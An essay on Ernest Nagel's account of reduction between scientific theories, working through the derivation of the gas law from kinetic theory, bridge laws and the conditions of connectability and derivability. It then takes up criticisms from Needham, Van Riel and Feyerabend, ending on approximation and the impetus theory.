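# Nagel's account of reduction between theories and the objection from multiple realisation

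## What does it mean for one scientific theory to reduce to another?

One scientific theory reduces to another when the second can explain the laws of the first. The textbook case is thermodynamics, the science of heat, which nineteenth-century physicists explained by the motions of molecules. Most later writers either build on or attack the account in Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). Nagel held that in a reduction, the laws of the reduced theory follow logically from the laws of the other theory, together with added statements that link their vocabularies. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor later objected that one property, such as pain, can occur in physically very different things, and that the linking statements therefore do not exist or are not laws.

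Gases are a simple place to start. If a piston compresses the air in a closed cylinder to half its volume at a constant temperature, the pressure doubles. If the air is heated at a fixed volume, the pressure rises in proportion to the absolute temperature (the temperature measured from absolute zero). The Boyle–Charles law combines both facts in one equation, pV = kT, where p is the pressure, V the volume, T the absolute temperature and k a constant for the given quantity of gas. Experimenters discovered this with gauges and thermometers, and people can use the law without any view about what air is made of.

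Now suppose that a gas consists of tiny, perfectly elastic molecules that fly about and bounce off the walls of a cubical box with sides of length L. A molecule of mass m that heads straight for one wall at speed v bounces back, which changes its momentum by 2mv, and it returns to the same wall after a time 2L/v. Its average force on the wall is therefore mv²/L. The pressure is the total force from all the molecules divided by the area of the wall. Because the molecules move in three dimensions, only a third of their kinetic energy belongs to movement between any one pair of walls. The result is pV = 2E/3, where E is the total kinetic energy of the molecules. For a litre of gas at ordinary atmospheric pressure, E is about 150 joules, enough to lift a one-kilogram weight about fifteen metres.

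The Boyle–Charles law is pV = kT, and mechanics gives pV = 2E/3. The law therefore follows from mechanics if 2E/3 equals kT, that is, if the absolute temperature of a gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Nagel took this derivation as his model for reductions in general.

A physicist may be content at this point, but a philosopher wants to know exactly what the physicist has achieved, and how the word "temperature" got into the conclusion when it occurs nowhere in Newton's laws of motion. Nagel imagines a layman who learns that temperature is molecular energy and wonders what people were talking about when they said that the milk was at 10 °C, since most of them knew nothing about molecules. The layman may decide that hot and cold are illusions and only the molecules are real, or that thermometer readings are real and the molecules are a fiction. Nagel thought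 that philosophers had drawn many grand conclusions like these because they had not looked closely at what a reduction requires.

### Parts, properties and laws

Someone who says that heat, life or the mind "reduces to physics" may be making any of three claims. The first is about composition: gases consist of molecules, animals consist of cells, and everything ultimately consists of the same elementary particles. The second is about properties: the temperature of a gas is identical to a certain mechanical property of it, and pain is identical to a certain state of the nervous system. The third, which Nagel's account concerns, is about laws: the laws of thermodynamics, or of psychology, follow logically from the laws of physics.

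The claim about composition is the easiest to accept, but it settles the least. Nagel had called it "constitutive reduction" in *The Logic of Reduction in the Sciences* (1935). A building consists of bricks and mortar in a certain arrangement, and an organic body consists of cells. But scientists usually describe parts by how they behave outside the whole, and the whole's behaviour may not be deducible from such descriptions. A biologist can therefore doubt that the laws of living bodies follow from the laws of their organs taken separately, and still reject vitalism, the doctrine that living things contain a non-physical ingredient.

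When we discuss properties, we need to distinguish tokens from types. A token is a particular event, such as the headache a certain woman had last Tuesday. A type is a kind of event, such as headache. Tuesday's headache could be a physical event in her nervous system even if there is no physical property that all headaches, and nothing else, share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* describes a position, non-reductive physicalism, whose defenders accept that every particular mental event is physical but deny that psychological kinds reduce to physical kinds. Putnam and Fodor's objection depends on this distinction.

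For Nagel, whether one science reduces to another depends on whether its laws follow logically from the proposed premises and whether there are good grounds for those premises. He distrusted asking instead whether one property can be deduced from another. He cites the philosopher Brand Blanshard, who argued that psychology must be independent of physics because a headache is not an arrangement of particles in the skull. Nagel replied that nobody can settle the matter by inspecting the "natures" of headaches and particles. Scientists cannot observe the nature of a molecule directly. They have to state it in a theory, and what follows from it depends on which theory they state. No one could derive the laws of chemistry from the atomic physics of around 1910, but quantum theory has made a good part of the derivation possible. Nagel's account also doesn't imply that a successful reduction makes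 anything unreal. If physiologists found the exact conditions under which headaches occur, they would have explained headaches, and the headaches would still be real.

I would be too quick, though, to conclude that the claim about properties drops out.

The derivation for gases needs a statement linking temperature to molecular energy. This statement could describe two properties that always occur together or one property with two names. Much of the later dispute is about what kind of linking statement a reduction requires.

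### Explanation by laws

Nagel's view of reduction rests on a view of explanation that Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, introduce with the example of a thermometer. When a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, the column drops briefly before it rises rapidly. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves the mercury more room. Then the mercury warms and the column rises, because mercury expands much more than glass. Some premises of the full explanation state particular conditions, such as that the tube is glass and the water is hot. Others state general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together, the premises entail that the mercury will first drop and then rise.

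Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim hold that in a scientific explanation, the sentence to be explained follows logically from the premises. The premises must be true and testable by experience, and must include laws that the deduction needs. A law, in their strict sense, is a general statement that whenever conditions of one kind occur, an event of a certain other kind occurs too, without exception. They set aside statistical laws, which give only the percentage of cases in which this happens. A theory is a body of general statements with a few basic postulates from which the rest follow.

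Natural kinds are the classes of things that figure in laws. Copper is an example, since it is a law that copper conducts electricity, and testing one piece is a reliable way to learn about others. The things somebody bought in Vienna on a Monday also form a class, but there are no laws about that class, and we can't predict what the eleventh item will be like by studying the first ten.

A law can be explained by deducing it from other laws. Hempel and Oppenheim's example is Galileo's law of falling bodies, which physicists deduce from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation together with the mass and radius of the earth. A reduction in Nagel's sense does the same for a whole body of laws, usually with premises from a different science. The theory whose laws are derived is the *reduced theory*, and the theory that supplies the premises is the *reducing theory*. Galileo's law and Newton's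 laws both describe distances and times, but thermodynamics uses some terms that mechanics lacks. Nagel therefore also required a link between each such term and the reducing theory.

An account of reduction built on the deductive model of explanation has the same problems as that model. In *Ernest Nagel*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, Suppes (1994) reports that Nagel thought deductive explanations were the best examples of scientific explanation but saw how hard it is to say what makes a deduction more than trivial. For example, any law follows from itself, but nobody would call that an explanation. Suppes thinks philosophers have still not fully analysed the notion.

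### Two descriptions of a gas

Thermodynamics deals with bodies as wholes. It shares some terms, such as volume and pressure, with mechanics, but temperature, heat and entropy are its own. Nagel points out that a student can learn and test its laws without assuming anything about the microscopic structure of matter. Statistical mechanics combines Newton's laws with a hypothesis about the microscopic constituents of bodies. It also needs an assumption about probabilities, because nobody can find out where each molecule is and how fast it is moving.

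A *microstate* of a gas is a full specification of the position and momentum of every molecule. A litre of gas under standard conditions contains about 2.7 × 10²² molecules, and each needs three numbers for its position and three for its momentum, so a microstate of that litre is a list of some 1.6 × 10²³ numbers. Specifying a *macrostate* takes only a few numbers, such as the volume and the total energy. An enormous number of microstates are compatible with any one macrostate.

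Ludwig Boltzmann used statistical reasoning about molecules to interpret the second law of thermodynamics, that the entropy of a closed system never decreases. Suppose a box holds four numbered molecules, and we record only whether each is in the left or the right half. There are sixteen possible arrangements. Two molecules are on each side in six of them, and all four are on the left in just one. If every arrangement is equally probable, an even split is six times as probable as having all four on the left. With a hundred molecules, the chance of finding them all on the left is about one in 10³⁰. Nagel describes a similar assumption for real gases. We divide the space into many small volumes and the range of velocities into many small intervals, pair each volume with each interval, and treat a molecule as equally likely to be in any of the resulting cells, subject to limits such as the total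 energy.

### The unity of science

Interest in reduction grew out of a larger project to unify science. In the 1920s and 1930s the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists at the centre of logical empiricism, called for a unity of science without metaphysics, but its members disagreed about what form it should take. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Science* (2007), Rudolf Carnap pictured a hierarchy of concepts and laws with physics at the base, while Otto Neurath preferred the model of an encyclopedia, in which the sciences cooperate and borrow from one another without forming a hierarchy. Neurath proposed a series of international congresses on the subject, which ran from Paris in 1935 to Chicago in 1941.

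The motives were partly practical. Neurath feared that specialists were leaving gaps between their fields, contradicting one another without realising it and inventing several names for the same thing. A common language would help, provided anyone could check the statements made in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism* stresses that neither man required that language to be the language of physics proper; ordinary talk of objects in space and time would be enough. The demand that every science reduce to fundamental physics is different and much stronger.

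Nagel met the logical empiricists at a congress in Prague in September 1934 and then attended meetings of the Vienna Circle, which he found rather disappointing. In a letter to Carnap, quoted in Neuber and Tuboly's *Ernest Nagel* (2022), he likened most of those present to a congregation singing in chorus with Moritz Schlick, the Circle's leader. The journal *Erkenntnis* published his 1935 paper with a German summary by Hempel.

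In that paper Nagel distinguished six senses of "reduction". Besides the constitutive sense there is selective reduction, in which an inquirer attends to some of a thing's behaviour and ignores the rest, as when the same laws of motion cover a billiard ball and a falling man. In characteristic reduction, some piece of a thing's behaviour can be inferred from its parts and their arrangement. Complete reduction also yields the law that connects such pieces of behaviour; Nagel's example is the action of the stomach on certain salts. Formal reduction is a match in mathematical form between the laws of two fields, such as electric currents and mechanical systems. Epistemic reduction translates statements into statements about possible sense experience. A science may reduce to another in some of these senses but not others. Complete reduction is the closest precursor of the 1961 account.

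In his 1935 paper, Nagel denied that anyone can infer a body's temperature from its microscopic constituents if the description of those constituents leaves temperature out. He held that any apparent inference depends on a tacitly introduced "ad hoc function" that correlates the two. By 1961 he had made this function explicit as the statement that 2E/3 equals kT, and he treated it as a premise that the reduction must have and that independent evidence can support. "The Meaning of Reduction in the Natural Sciences" (1949), published between these two works, was his first detailed study of how thermodynamics reduces to statistical mechanics. Suppes's biographical entry *Nagel, Ernest* credits it with showing how complicated a real case is compared with the generalities philosophers had been used to.

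The boldest statement of the unity programme came from Oppenheim and Putnam, in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958). This is the same Putnam who within a decade would argue against it. They arranged the objects of science on six levels:

1. elementary particles
2. atoms
3. molecules
4. cells
5. multicellular living things
6. social groups

A *micro-reduction* reduces the science of some objects to the science of their parts. Oppenheim and Putnam divided the objects of science into levels, with everything above the lowest level made up entirely of things from the level below. They proposed that the science of each level would in time be micro-reduced to the science of the next one down. Since a chain of micro-reductions is itself a micro-reduction, the whole of science would then reduce to the physics of particles. They thought it absurd to look for an explanation of human behaviour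 directly in atomic physics. Instead, psychology would be explained in terms of nerve cells, cells in terms of their chemistry, and molecules in terms of atoms.

Oppenheim and Putnam offered the reduction of higher-level sciences to lower-level ones as a working hypothesis. Some of their evidence came from explanations that scientists had already found. For example, James Watson and Francis Crick's model of DNA led to an explanation of how genetic material copies itself. They admitted that there were few such explanations for social groups. They also gave indirect evidence that lower-level things existed before higher-level ones, and that chemists can sometimes build the higher from the lower. At the University of California, for example, researchers had mixed a virus's protein with nucleic acid and obtained a working virus that infected plants. This is excellent evidence about composition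 and causes but weaker evidence about laws because, as Nagel had pointed out in 1935, a thing can consist of certain parts without its behaviour being deducible from a given description of them. Oppenheim and Putnam partly conceded this. They insisted that a claim of reducibility has no clear content until someone fixes the list of terms allowed at each level. Otherwise one could invent a property "Tran", which an atom has if it belongs to a transparent substance, and "explain" the transparency of water by saying that its atoms have Tran.

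Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam used a looser concept of reduction than Nagel's. They took it from John Kemeny and Oppenheim, for whom one theory reduces to another if the second can explain all the observations that the first explains and is at least as well systematised. The old theory's laws need not follow from the new theory, and its theoretical terms need no counterparts there. Scientists can use the new theory in place of the old one. An argument that the two theories' vocabularies are not linked therefore threatens Nagel's kind of reduction more directly than Oppenheim and Putnam's. Nagel did not predict that science would end in a single theory. He noted that many outstanding physicists doubted whether such a theory was possible, and he treated each proposed reduction as a question about two particular sciences at a particular time.

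## What did Nagel require of a reduction?

Nagel opens chapter 11 of *The Structure of Science* with a largely uncontroversial definition of reduction as the explanation of a theory, or of a set of experimental laws, by a theory usually from a different field. He calls the field of the reduced theory the secondary science and that of the reducing theory the primary science. The rest of the chapter makes this definition strict by adding two formal conditions, which concern what follows logically from what, and several nonformal ones, which concern evidence and usefulness. Later writers have paid much more attention to the formal conditions.

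### Reductions with and without new vocabulary

Nagel calls a reduction *homogeneous* when the two theories share a vocabulary. Such reductions are so ordinary that few people would use the word for them. Physicists first worked out mechanics for point masses, bodies whose size is negligible compared with the distances between them, and later extended it to rigid bodies and to bodies that bend. Galileo's laws of falling bodies belonged to a science of motion on earth, which in his day was separate from the science of the heavens, and Newton's theory covered both. A falling stone and a moon both have positions, speeds and masses, so nobody had to explain how a term such as "distance" came to appear in Newton's conclusions. Galileo's law follows from Newton's theory only approximately, but that difficulty has nothing to do with vocabulary.

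In a *heterogeneous* reduction, the reduced theory contains terms that the reducing theory lacks. Before discussing this case, Nagel describes someone who knows about temperature only from using a mercury thermometer. This person hears that a certain substance melts at 15,000 degrees and thinks the statement is nonsense, since mercury turns to vapour a little above 350 °C. Elementary physics clears up the confusion, because physicists also measure temperature by a body's electrical resistance or by the current in a thermocouple, and they know laws that relate these methods to one another. The word "temperature" therefore has a wider use than the person thought.

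The kinetic theory of gases is more puzzling because it describes only molecules in motion, yet some textbooks claim that temperature is "by definition" the mean kinetic energy of molecules. Considering a wider range of thermometers does not resolve this puzzle.

### Connectability and derivability

With a few unimportant exceptions, the conclusion of a valid argument can't contain a term that is absent from its premises. Suppose that pV = kT followed by logic alone from premises about molecules that never mention temperature. Because the rules of logic don't depend on what T stands for, the same steps would prove pV = kX for any quantity X, including the temperature plus one degree. But pV = kT and pV = k(T + 1) contradict each other, so the premises would be inconsistent. Nagel makes a similar point in a footnote, where he says that if the gas law followed from the kinetic theory by logic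 alone, so would its denial, and the kinetic theory would contradict itself.

The exceptions are arguments that would still be valid if the new word were replaced with another. We can infer "it is raining or the milk is warm" from "it is raining", but we could replace "the milk is warm" with any other statement about the milk. Some other apparent exceptions leave out a premise. For example, "Smith's shirt is red, so it is coloured" depends on the unstated premise that red things are coloured.

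The word "temperature" must therefore come from an added premise. If a term A of the reduced theory is missing from the reducing theory, Nagel's condition of *connectability* requires an assumption that relates what A stands for to something the reducing theory describes. Later writers call such an assumption a *bridge law*. Nagel's condition of *derivability* requires that all the laws of the reduced theory, including those that contain A, follow logically from the reducing theory together with the bridge laws.

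Derivability requires connectability, since the derivation would fail without a link, but connectability doesn't guarantee derivability. Suppose we accept 2E/3 = kT but know nothing about how molecules collide. We can translate the gas law into molecular terms, as pV = 2E/3, but we can't prove it. Kemeny and Oppenheim had pointed out that we could then add the translated law to the reducing theory as a new postulate. Nagel replies that such a postulate might explain almost nothing, and that this approach requires a link that holds in both directions, which some links don't.

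Both conditions assume that scientists have stated their axioms and laws explicitly and given every term a fixed meaning. Nagel admits that few if any working sciences meet this standard. He calls it an ideal, and thinks that the further a science falls short of it, the harder it is to know whether a reduction has succeeded.

### The premises of the gas law

The premises of the gas derivation vary widely in generality. Newton's laws of motion apply to planets as well as molecules. The hypothesis that a gas consists of tiny elastic molecules applies only to gases, as does the assumption that a molecule is equally likely to be in any of the small cells of position and velocity. Mechanics alone would not be enough for the derivation, but Nagel suggests that people still speak of a reduction "to mechanics" because Newton's laws are the most general of the premises. If physicists revised their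 hypothesis about molecules and kept Newton's laws, hardly anyone would withdraw the claim of reduction.

Temperature needs a bridge law, 2E/3 = kT, which turns the molecular result, pV = 2E/3, into the Boyle–Charles law, pV = kT. Pressure doesn't need one because it means force per unit area in both sciences.

Nagel calls E the mean kinetic energy of the molecules, but the equations are correct only if E is their total kinetic energy. One mole of gas contains about 6.02 × 10²³ molecules. At 300 K (27 °C), their average kinetic energy is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the total is about 3,740 joules, and pV, which is two thirds of the total, is about 2,494 joules. The gas law gives the same result, since k for one mole is 8.314 joules per kelvin and 8.314 × 300 is about 2,494. At atmospheric pressure, the gas fills about 24.6 litres. If E were the average for a single molecule, pV would be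 only about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the mole would fit into a cube a few millionths of a millimetre across. The slip does not affect the logic, because the total and the average are proportional for a fixed quantity of gas.

The bridge law must also be restricted to gases in equilibrium. The molecules of a gas have an average kinetic energy at every moment, even while the gas is rushing through a valve, but according to thermodynamics, a body has a temperature only when it is in equilibrium. Needham (2010), in *Nagel's analysis of reduction*, argues that this restriction makes the supposed reduction circular. When a gas is in equilibrium, its energy is distributed among its molecules according to the Boltzmann distribution, and the formula for that distribution contains the temperature. Physicists first derive the formula with an unknown constant, β, in place of the temperature, then find β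 using a law from thermodynamics that relates temperature to energy and entropy.

This last step looks to me like a bridge law rather than a circle.

Physicists can identify the equilibrium pattern without mentioning temperature, as the one the molecules can produce in the most ways for a given total energy. They need thermodynamics only to establish which thermal quantity β corresponds to. Nagel never expected them to establish that from mechanics alone.

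### Meaning, convention or hypothesis

Nagel considers three kinds of link. The first is a link of meaning, as when one term is synonymous with another or entails it. The second is a convention, which scientists adopt to connect a theoretical term with measurement. The third is a factual hypothesis that whenever a certain state described by the reducing theory occurs, a certain state described by the reduced theory occurs too. Scientists can test such a hypothesis only if they can identify the two states separately, so the expressions for them must differ in meaning.

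Nagel rules out the first kind of connection, one of meaning, for temperature. People can know what "the milk is at 10 °C" means without having heard of molecules, and no standard account of the kinetic theory defends the theory's postulate about temperature by analysing the word.

Nagel argues that the derivation of the Boyle–Charles law needs an extra premise even if physicists have since redefined "temperature" as molecular energy. He calls the claim that the redefinition removes this need "unwitting double talk". Physicists are free to redefine the word, but the people who discovered the law used it in the old sense. With the new definition, the derivation produces a sentence that looks just like the law but means something else. Deriving the law itself still requires the premise that a body with a certain temperature in the old sense also has the matching temperature in the new sense.

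Nagel finds it harder to choose between a convention and a hypothesis. Physicists cannot directly measure the energy of the molecules in a gas. If a textbook introduces the kinetic theory by linking that energy to temperature, and gives no other link between the theory and experiment, then no experiment can show that the link is wrong, and it works as a convention. But another textbook might begin with viscosity, which is a fluid's resistance to flow, or with the flow of heat. Readers could then calculate the molecular energy from measurements of those and test whether it is proportional to the temperature, so the same link would be a hypothesis. Nagel concludes that the link's status depends on how the textbook presents the theory. For his purposes, it is enough that the derivation needs the link and that the meanings of the words do not guarantee it.

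I find this too generous to conventions. The order of chapters in a textbook affects what a student can test by page ten, but it doesn't affect how much evidence physicists have. If the energy they calculated from viscosity were not proportional to the thermometer reading, they would have to revise something, whatever they called the postulate. Van Riel (2011), in *Nagelian Reduction beyond the Nagel Model*, argues more broadly that Nagel's official model conflicts with Nagel's careful remarks while developing it. Conventions are one of the examples in the 2010 draft of the article, since Nagel wants evidence for the premises of a reduction and there can't be evidence for a convention. Van Riel adds that Nagel denied in a 1970 paper that bridge laws are arbitrary stipulations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same paper describes them as stating either that two properties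 are identical or that a law of nature relates the things to which the two terms apply.

### Is strict deduction worth the trouble?

Needham defends the demand for deduction with an example from geometry. For centuries, mathematicians thought that Euclid's theorems followed from his axioms. When David Hilbert wrote out every step, he discovered that the traditional proofs relied on further assumptions, some of them long and complicated. A claim about reduction can also depend on unstated assumptions. Someone who says that thermodynamics reduces to mechanics should be able to list everything the derivation uses, which turns out to include more than mechanics.

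The bridge laws are on that list too, and Needham infers that they are part of the real reducing theory. That theory then contains the word "temperature", so the distinction between homogeneous and heterogeneous reductions disappears. This is partly a matter of what we count as the reducing theory, but it does show that thermodynamics reduces to mechanics plus some statements about temperature, never to mechanics alone. How much this matters depends on what those statements mean. The bridge law adds no new property if temperature and molecular energy are one property under two names, but if they are two properties that always occur together, the reduction leaves their correlation unexplained.

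In *Against Rigour* (2026), Alexander Franklin accepts Nagel's opening definition of reduction as explanation but would drop the formal conditions altogether, because he thinks they distract philosophers from the questions that first interested them. His example is the change from a gas to a liquid. Thermodynamics defines such a change by a sudden jump in the rate at which a quantity called free energy varies. In statistical mechanics, that rate can jump only if there are infinitely many molecules, and otherwise it varies smoothly. Some philosophers have concluded that the reduction fails, since no real gas has infinitely many molecules. Franklin thinks they should spend less time on whether the bridge law is acceptable and more on how molecules produce such an abrupt change.

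He may well be right about priorities. Still, the infinite number of molecules is the kind of hidden assumption Needham wants people to notice, and they can easily miss it unless they compare the two definitions strictly. Anyone explaining condensation informally would also have to say why treating a finite number of molecules as infinite is harmless.

### The nonformal conditions

Deducibility alone is too weak a requirement for reduction. Needham points out that adding the premise "if the reducing theory is true, then so is the reduced theory" would make any reduction succeed. Nagel himself wrote that anyone who may choose premises arbitrarily can derive a science without much difficulty, and he added conditions that separate important reductions from trivial ones.

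Nagel thinks the premises of a reduction should be supported by evidence other than the reduction itself, though he thinks it too much to ask that they be known to be true. For example, before physicists reduced thermodynamics to mechanics, chemists had found evidence for molecules in the proportions in which substances combine, and physicists had tested Newton's laws on many things besides gases.

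The bridge law is more vulnerable. We could calculate E from the pressure and volume, using pV = 2E/3, and then check whether it is proportional to the temperature, but that would only test the Boyle–Charles law again. Nagel concedes that if this law were the theory's only result, the postulate about temperature would be ad hoc and the theory would bear only "artificially suspended fruit". But the postulate has other consequences. For example, it implies that heating one mole of gas by one kelvin at a fixed volume adds about 12.5 joules to the kinetic energy of its molecules. Helium and argon need this much heat, while nitrogen needs more because its molecules also rotate.

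A good reduction should also lead to new laws or correct old ones. The Boyle–Charles law is accurate only for gases far above the temperature at which they liquefy. Its derivation assumes that molecules take up no space and exert no forces on each other except when they collide. If we assume instead that they have some size and attract each other slightly, we can derive van der Waals' law, which for one mole is

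(p + a/V²)(V − b) = kT

where a reflects the strength of the attraction and b the space that the molecules take up. For a mole of carbon dioxide squeezed into one litre at 300 K, the Boyle–Charles law predicts a pressure of about 24.6 atmospheres, and van der Waals' law predicts about 22.1. Nagel notes that the newer law describes real gases better and that physicists can reach it without changing the basic ideas of the kinetic theory.

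Nagel also values reductions that reveal unexpected connections. In classical thermodynamics, the Boyle–Charles law and the second law are separate assumptions, but both follow from statistical mechanics. His most striking example is Avogadro's number, which he defines as the number of molecules in a litre of gas under standard conditions, though chemists now use the name for the number in a mole. The constant k in the gas law depends on this number. Dividing the value of k for one mole, 8.314 joules per kelvin, by the 6.02 × 10²³ molecules in a mole gives Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Scientists can also calculate Avogadro's number from Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles suspended in a fluid, and from the structure of crystals. The results agree, so evidence about crystals indirectly supports a law about gases, a connection that the gas law alone does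 not suggest.

Finally, Nagel thought that a claim that one theory reduces to another must specify a date. The thermodynamics of his time reduces to the statistical mechanics that Boltzmann helped to create, but not to the mechanics of 1700, which had no suitable assumptions about molecules. The date also affects whether a reduction is worth attempting. A physical theory of living things, even a correct one, may be of little use to botanists when their main need is to classify plants. Geneticists might do better with the theory of the gene than with quantum mechanics, whose calculations are too cumbersome for questions about inheritance. Nagel suspected that many arguments about whether biology is "autonomous" were really disagreements about what biologists should work on next.

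### Statements, properties and headaches

When Nagel says that reduction relates statements and not properties, he is partly objecting to arguments from the supposed natures of things instead of from a stated theory. Besides Blanshard's claim about headaches, he cites the philosopher C. D. Broad's claim that no one could deduce how water behaves from even the most complete knowledge of its components.

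His insistence on statements also leads him to criticise Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that could foretell the whole future because it knew the position and momentum of every particle and all the forces between them. According to Nagel, Laplace was wrong if this intelligence had to reason logically. It could predict where every molecule in a glass of milk would be tomorrow, but to deduce that the milk would be at 10 °C it would also need a bridge law, because the word "temperature" would not occur in its other premises. Nagel maintains that this is a fact about logic and does not show that heat and motion are fundamentally separate in nature.

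Nagel treats headaches in the same way. Physiologists who explained them would have found that headaches do in fact occur under certain conditions. They would not have shown that "headache" means the same as some physiological description, or that the connection is logically necessary.

Van Riel thinks that this example fits badly with the official model. Nagel defined reduction as the explanation of one theory by another, but the physiologists explain the occurrence of headaches. In his draft, Van Riel argues that explaining occurrences is more basic than explaining theories. An earthquake can explain why some windows broke. The sentence "there was an earthquake" explains the sentence "some windows broke", if it does so at all, only because of what happened to the ground and the windows. In the same way, one theory explains another only because the facts that the first describes explain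 the facts that the second describes. I find this convincing, and Nagel could accept it without giving up much. He could still say that we can check such an explanation only by stating the facts and seeing what follows.

Van Riel is less convincing in claiming that Nagel always took bridge laws to state identities. Part of his evidence is a 1961 passage in which Nagel writes about reductions making different traits out to be "really identical". But Nagel is describing how a reduction *seems* to someone baffled by it, and he goes on to treat the bafflement as a problem to be solved. Nagel's 1970 paper is much better evidence, but identity is only one of the options there.

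### Three formal worries

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three formal problems with defining reduction as derivation with the help of bridge laws. Every theory would reduce to itself, since every theory follows from itself. Every theory would also reduce to any inconsistent theory, since everything follows from a contradiction. Two theories could each reduce to the other, although we expect reduction to run in only one direction.

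Van Riel thinks that Nagel could easily deal with the first two in the spirit of his nonformal conditions, by requiring a well-established reducing theory and a derivation in which the bridge laws do essential work. The second requirement stops thermodynamics from reducing to itself, because that derivation uses no bridge laws. But it also excludes the reduction of Galileo's laws to Newton's, and all other homogeneous reductions. It would be better to appeal to the condition about new laws and connections, since nobody learns anything new about heat by deriving thermodynamics from itself.

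A more careful opponent could pose a harder case by adding one newly discovered law about heat to thermodynamics. The enlarged theory has good evidence behind it, implies all of thermodynamics and adds something new about the same subject, yet it would be silly to say that thermodynamics had been reduced to it. Nagel's answer is in his description of a developed theory, not in his list of nonformal conditions. He expects such a theory to have a small number of postulates that share theoretical terms, and to contain no assumption that merely accounts for one or two laws, as the added law does. This answer depends on how well we can judge whether a theory is unified, and Nagel doesn't offer an exact test for that.

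The second worry is less serious. Suppose a theory contains both the claim that gases consist of molecules and its denial. It implies the Boyle–Charles law and the law's negation, along with every possible result of every experiment. No result can therefore be evidence for it, so it fails the requirement of independent evidence. An inconsistent theory would also make bridge laws unnecessary, because "temperature" could appear in its consequences without a law linking that term to the theory's own. Nagel's argument for connectability therefore assumes that the reducing theory is consistent.

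The third worry arises with two formulations of mechanics, one in terms of forces and the other in terms of energies, each of which we can derive from the other. The formal conditions would allow each to reduce to the other. This can't happen with thermodynamics and mechanics, because we can't derive how two molecules collide from the gas law and its bridge law. But a definition of reduction should guarantee that it runs in only one direction, and it isn't obvious that the nonformal conditions do. Van Riel reads Nagel as requiring the reducing theory to be *better* established than the reduced one. This would rule out mutual reduction, because two theories can't each be better established than the other.

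Nagel's 1961 text only weakly supports that reading. Nagel requires some evidence for the reducing theory, and he observes that the evidence for the kinetic theory comes from many fields, but he never says that it must be stronger than the evidence for thermodynamics. Such a rule would also have odd consequences. Needham mentions that the physicist Pierre Duhem relied on thermodynamics and did not take atomic theories seriously. If most physicists of the time had shared his view, the rule would imply that Boltzmann had not reduced anything, however good his derivations were. Without the rule, we have to rely on the requirement for new or corrected laws, and two theories might in principle each supply such laws for the other.

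Nagel introduces the nonformal conditions to distinguish trivial achievements from noteworthy ones. Read literally, this means that a theory does reduce to itself, but that the reduction is worthless. Making the conditions part of the definition of reduction avoids that result, but then whether one theory reduces to another depends on how much evidence scientists have at the time. Nagel would probably not have minded, since he held that claims about reducibility need a date. It would be less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether psychology reduces to physics regardless of what anyone has discovered so far.

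## Does the old theory have to follow exactly from the new one?

Nagel knew that Galileo's law of falling bodies follows from Newton's theory only approximately, but in 1961 he did not treat this as a serious problem. A year later, in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, Paul Feyerabend argued that it ruins the deductive account of reduction. He thought that a more general theory in physics usually contradicts the one it replaces, so the old theory cannot follow from the new one. He also thought that the change of theory alters the meanings of the old words, so that even a derived sentence that looks just like the old law is a different statement.

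### A stone that falls a hundred metres

According to Galileo, a body that falls freely near the ground gains speed at a constant rate, about 9.8 metres per second every second. According to Newton, the earth's pull weakens with the square of the distance from the earth's centre, so the stone's acceleration grows slightly on the way down. At a height H above the ground it is

g × (R / (R + H))²

where g is the acceleration at ground level and R is the earth's radius. When H is much smaller than R, this is less than g by a fraction of about 2H/R. For a fall of 100 metres, with R at 6,371 kilometres, the fraction is 200/6,371,000, or about 0.003 per cent. The fall takes about 4.5 seconds, and by the end of it the stone is 2.6 millimetres higher than Galileo's law predicts if we use the ground value of g throughout. Nobody in the seventeenth century could have measured that.

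The difference is tiny, but it blocks the deduction. Newton's theory and a true description of the earth together imply that the acceleration is not constant. If those premises are true, Galileo's law is false, and true premises cannot entail a false conclusion. We could derive the law exactly by adding that gravity near the earth is equally strong at every height, but that is false too. Feyerabend ignores air resistance and the earth's rotation, but including them would make the mismatch worse. The example is also awkward for Hempel and Oppenheim, who had used Galileo's law to illustrate how one law explains another.

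People often told him that everybody knows explanations can be approximate. He replied that strict deduction was the core of the account, that anyone who drops it must offer another account, and that "by approximation" was too vague to be one. He doubted that a formal theory could accommodate approximation, because he thought it was partly subjective.

Feyerabend also considered the demand for deduction harmful. If scientists could use a new theory in some field only when it agreed with the theory already in use there, they would have to reject a rival that fit all the same observations merely because it came second. They would also miss some tests of the existing theory. He thought physicists could not have found the exceptions to the second law of thermodynamics without the kinetic theory, which contradicts the strict form of that law.

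This part of the argument goes beyond what Nagel held. Nagel was defining reduction, so a physicist who agrees with him can still accept a theory that contradicts its predecessor and deny that the predecessor reduces to it. The real difficulty is that Galileo's science would then not reduce to Newton's, even though Nagel used the pair as an example of reduction.

### Impetus and temperature

The main example of changed meaning comes from the Middle Ages. Aristotle had taught that anything in motion needs something to keep it moving, which makes it hard to explain why a stone flies on after it has left the hand. According to the impetus theory, the hand passes an inner force to the stone, its impetus, which air and gravity gradually use up. If nothing outside the stone acted on it, its impetus would stay constant and it would keep moving at the same speed, as Newton's first law also predicts.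 The suggested measure of impetus, mass times velocity, is also the measure of momentum in Newton's theory.

The law of impetus still doesn't follow from Newton's theory. An impetus is a force that keeps the stone going, but by Newton's second law the total force on a stone moving at constant velocity is zero. Momentum has the right size, but it does not push the stone along. A bridge law equating impetus with momentum would imply that a moving body always has an impetus, which contradicts Newton's theory. Feyerabend calls such concepts *incommensurable*, because we can neither define one of them in the terms of the other theory nor connect the two by a statement consistent with that theory.

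Nagel could accept all of this. Impetus doesn't exist, and a theory about something that doesn't exist should not count as reducible. The example would count against him only if physicists regarded the impetus theory as reduced, but they regard it as abandoned.

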